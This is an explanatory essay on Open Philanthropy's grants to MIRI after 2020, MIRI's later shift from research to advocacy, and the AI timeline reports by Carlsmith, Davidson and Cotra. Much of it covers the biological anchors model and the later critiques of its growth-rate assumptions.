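MIRI's 2020 grant was also supposed to include money from Ben Delo, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose partnership with Open Philanthropy appears in the 2019 review. Open Philanthropy told MIRI that $1.46 million of the grant came from Delo and the rest from Open Philanthropy's main funders.

Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges, and had never received any funding from him, according to an update to the original announcement, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019). Before it learned of the charges, it had told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid instead, so MIRI lost no funding.

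Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) still reflects the plan, listing the grant at $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million below the actual amount. In the 2020 review, Karnofsky discussed outside donors without mentioning Delo, so anyone who read only the annual reviews would have learned that the partnership had begun but not that it had failed.

### What MIRI did with the support

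In December 2020, ten months after the award, Soares wrote that MIRI's main research programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The programme had looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that neural networks use to learn. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

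The 2016 reviewers had assessed agent foundations, not the newer programme, so this does not prove them right. But both approaches made little use of the deep-learning methods that the advisers expected to matter if transformative AI came soon.

MIRI's other work in 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a mathematical way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel also worked on "infra-Bayesianism", which models reasoning when every hypothesis the reasoner has considered may be false.

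Five years later, in a personal comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" that had produced ideas basic to later discussions of agency. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Although it comes from an insider, this opinion is unflattering about the years that the largest grant covered. A hits-based funder expects such failures, but without a published estimate of MIRI's chances, nobody can tell whether the grant was a good bet when it was made.

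MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. In 2023 it prioritized policy and public communication. Its leaders now thought alignment research would almost certainly be too slow to prevent human extinction, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a note to the announcement of these priorities. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that technical evidence would persuade officials and AI companies better than philosophical arguments.

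The earlier grants, made when MIRI was a research institute, helped to keep it going long enough to become largely an advocacy group. MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, which it attributed to major support in 2020 and 2021 and to its smaller research programme. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Other donors had also contributed, so nobody can trace those reserves to Open Philanthropy.

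There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another general support grant after 2020. MIRI did not know how many of its old funders would back its new strategy. Relations were not especially warm either. In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views about AI and that those views had controlled funding. He asked readers to check his account before he built a larger criticism on it.

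By then MIRI had much more public attention. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI's governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research.

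MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any of the four earlier grants. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) names Moskovitz as the donor of the $10 million and does not mention Coefficient Giving. These donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

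## Research on when transformative AI might arrive

Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and MIRI depended on Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which he had defended mainly by referring to private conversations. He set up the worldview investigations to write down beliefs like this one, with the arguments for and against, so that outsiders could criticise them. He would also count it as a major benefit if the work changed Open Philanthropy's views.

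In the 2019 review, Karnofsky called the work "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions drew on several fields and did not fit the methods of any. Each analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming an expert in any, get comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions to study thoroughly. Suitable researchers were hard to find, and the team added only one that year, Tom Davidson. The closest thing to a finished public example of this kind of work was an earlier report on which beings deserve moral concern.

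The slow pace also led the team to drop its other AI questions and ask only whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. The team postponed a thorough account of the risks such AI would pose, and was still working on that account a year later.

Karnofsky did not name the three drafts in the 2019 review. In the 2020 review, he listed three public reports on the question, by Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Davidson, which are probably the same three. He also listed a related report by David Roodman on economic growth, which could have been one of the drafts.

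### Carlsmith on the brain and Davidson on past failures

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measured computing power in FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He relied most on estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which suggested that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. The other methods were to scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, to derive an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and to look at how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹.

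A $10,000 chip could already perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 2020. But Carlsmith's figure is for running a brain-like system, and training one takes far more computation. One image-recognition network he mentioned needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, and training it took a billion times as much.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If each of the 64 years since 1956 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives a 1/66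 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

The rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which Davidson considered far too high. He preferred about 1/300, which changes the formula to 1/(n + 300) and lowers the chance by 2036 to 4%. That chance rises if each "try" is a given increase in researchers or computation instead of a calendar year, because both were growing fast. His weighted average was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and other settings he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition, so the 8% is a starting point for people who have not yet looked at what AI can do.

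### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra examined the technology in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), most of which she wrote between May 2019 and July 2020. She posted it on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, warning that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Ought, a grantee in the 2019 review, connected its forecasting software to her model so that readers could see other people's estimates of the inputs.

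In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train such an AI. The figures below come from a guide to the model published, with Cotra's feedback, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

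Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she made six estimates, or "anchors", from biology and weighted each one.

| Anchor | What training would require | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
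| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network on tasks with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
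| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once if the model predicts the next word of a text, but judging it might take months of experience if the model is learning to run a long project. The computation needed for training rises almost in proportion to the horizon. Cotra considered the right horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

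Some of the other inputs were very rough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. She raised the lifetime anchor, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The highest median is 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above the lowest.

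Cotra's second step was to estimate when anyone could afford the necessary computation. She assumed that its price would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

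For each year, the model then gives the probability that developers can afford enough computation. Cotra's estimate was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. These results depend heavily on the model's settings. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative estimate for 2036 was 2% and her aggressive estimate was 45%. Her best guess supported Karnofsky's 10%, but her conservative estimate did not.

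In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she now set a lower threshold for what the AI had to do. She had previously imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since that would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest. She also thought that such a system could probably learn from short feedback, which made the anchors with lower compute estimates more likely. However, she was somewhat surprised that language models had not found more commercial uses by then, four months before ChatGPT came out, and this pointed to a later date.

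### The error in the growth rate

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with real outcomes. The comparison uses effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms became three times as efficient.

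The difference matters a great deal over many years. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to gain ten orders of magnitude is 10 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

- at 3.6 times a year, 10 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 18 years;
- at 10.7 times a year, 10 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 9.7 years.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. The genome anchor's median is 10³³ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more. AI developers would reach that level in 2038 at the slower rate and around 2030 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2038 because she expected growth to slow and gave most of the weight to higher requirements.

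Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. Most of her error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year instead of three. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on anything transformative. But halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 1.7 times a year, so her estimate would have been much too low even without this adjustment. Alexander explains that the 2012 task had become easy, with little left to gain, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

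Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She also entered the rate of improvement as a single value, not a range, so the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised this in 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he assumed faster progress in algorithms, and his modified model had a median of 2036.

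### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought that better inputs could not fix the model. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) contains a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected AI to match it around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI still did not match the brain. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec knew how quickly hardware would improve, but also needed to know two things he did not: how quickly people would learn to build AI, and how much hardware they would need at each stage of that learning.

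Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation in different ways, just as they obviously use electricity in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that people take the comparison based on computation more seriously only because they understand it less. If he is right, neither the individual anchors nor an average of the six helps predict when AGI will arrive.

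Yudkowsky expected estimates that assume today's methods to usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but he thought the rate of improvement she assumed was absurdly slow. By his reckoning, it implied that programmers with the technology of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power.

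Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but he still found the method useful for setting a limit on AI timelines, as he argued in his reply, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build AI. If this would work, the year someone can afford it is roughly the latest date to expect AI, and discovering a cheaper method would bring the date forward. That is a good answer for a grantmaker that needed to know whether 2036 was plausible. But on this reading the median of 2050 is a cautious limit, while Cotra had treated it as close to her overall best guess.

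Alexander defends about half of the model. Up to early 2026, AI had improved mostly as Cotra expected, through more computation and steadily better algorithms, without a change of method as drastic as the one Alexander thought Yudkowsky had predicted. The strangest anchors, at the top and bottom, roughly cancel out, and removing them hardly changes the result. Correcting only the growth rates in Davidson's 2023 version of the model moves its median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI well before 2050, and that the anchors may have averaged out well by luck. Cotra's error about algorithmic progress also fits Yudkowsky's argument, since she forecast hardware well but misjudged the growth of knowledge.

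A LessWrong user rejected this defence in a reply that month. The user imagined an economist who gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of generous aliens, then says that the two cancel out. Nobody would trust the rest of that economist's forecast, the user argued, because the same method produced both the extremes and the middle. The user also thought that a change of the kind Yudkowsky meant had already happened, when developers began letting models use much more computation to answer a question. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter disagreed, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can take this approach.

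The reply is right that Alexander's correction supports only half of the model. Epoch AI can measure growth in computation, but nobody knows yet how much computation transformative AI requires. The date it arrives will help settle that question. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, the best models of 2026 are at about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the lifetime anchor but only a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, it will have needed about 10³¹ FLOP, and Cotra will have put most of her probability on figures at least a thousand times too high. If it arrives in the early 2030s, her average will look surprisingly good.

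### Forecasts in 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. According to Alexander, by February 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a full day.

Alexander uses these results to judge Cotra's horizons. He rules out the shortest horizons because AI that handles tasks of a few seconds has not transformed the world. He also doubts that AI must be able to plan over years, since most human projects are shorter or can be split into shorter parts. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. He warns, however, that test results may not carry over to real work. The comparison is also imprecise because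 Cotra's horizons concern training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still manage long tasks.

Forecasts for AGI still vary, and Alexander put the current range at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those who expected it later mostly thought that today's methods would ultimately fail, whereas Cotra's original estimate of 2050 assumed that they would work. In 2022, her revised median of 2040 was seen as a marked shift towards earlier dates, but it now falls in the later half of the range.

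### Whether the reports changed any funding

Open Philanthropy meant the reports to affect its grants. Carlsmith called the arrival date of advanced AI "decision-relevant" for grantmaking on AI risk, and Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), wrote that the research was done to inform long-termist giving. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander expected Cotra's report to affect "millions of dollars in funding".

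No grant is publicly known to have changed because of the three reports. In the 2020 review, Karnofsky linked no AI grant to them. He did credit a separate model, about how fast to spend on near-termist causes, with informing a decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. The three reports may have influenced decisions that Open Philanthropy never explained in public, such as how fast to expand its AI programme.

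After reading the reports, which outside experts had reviewed, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, almost the same as the 2016 estimate that had prompted them. He put the chance by 2060 at about 50%, and said he now believed more strongly that the 21st century could be the most important in history. He agreed with sceptics that the people discussing these questions were few, similar to one another and insular, but did not think Open Philanthropy should wait for a larger field to form.
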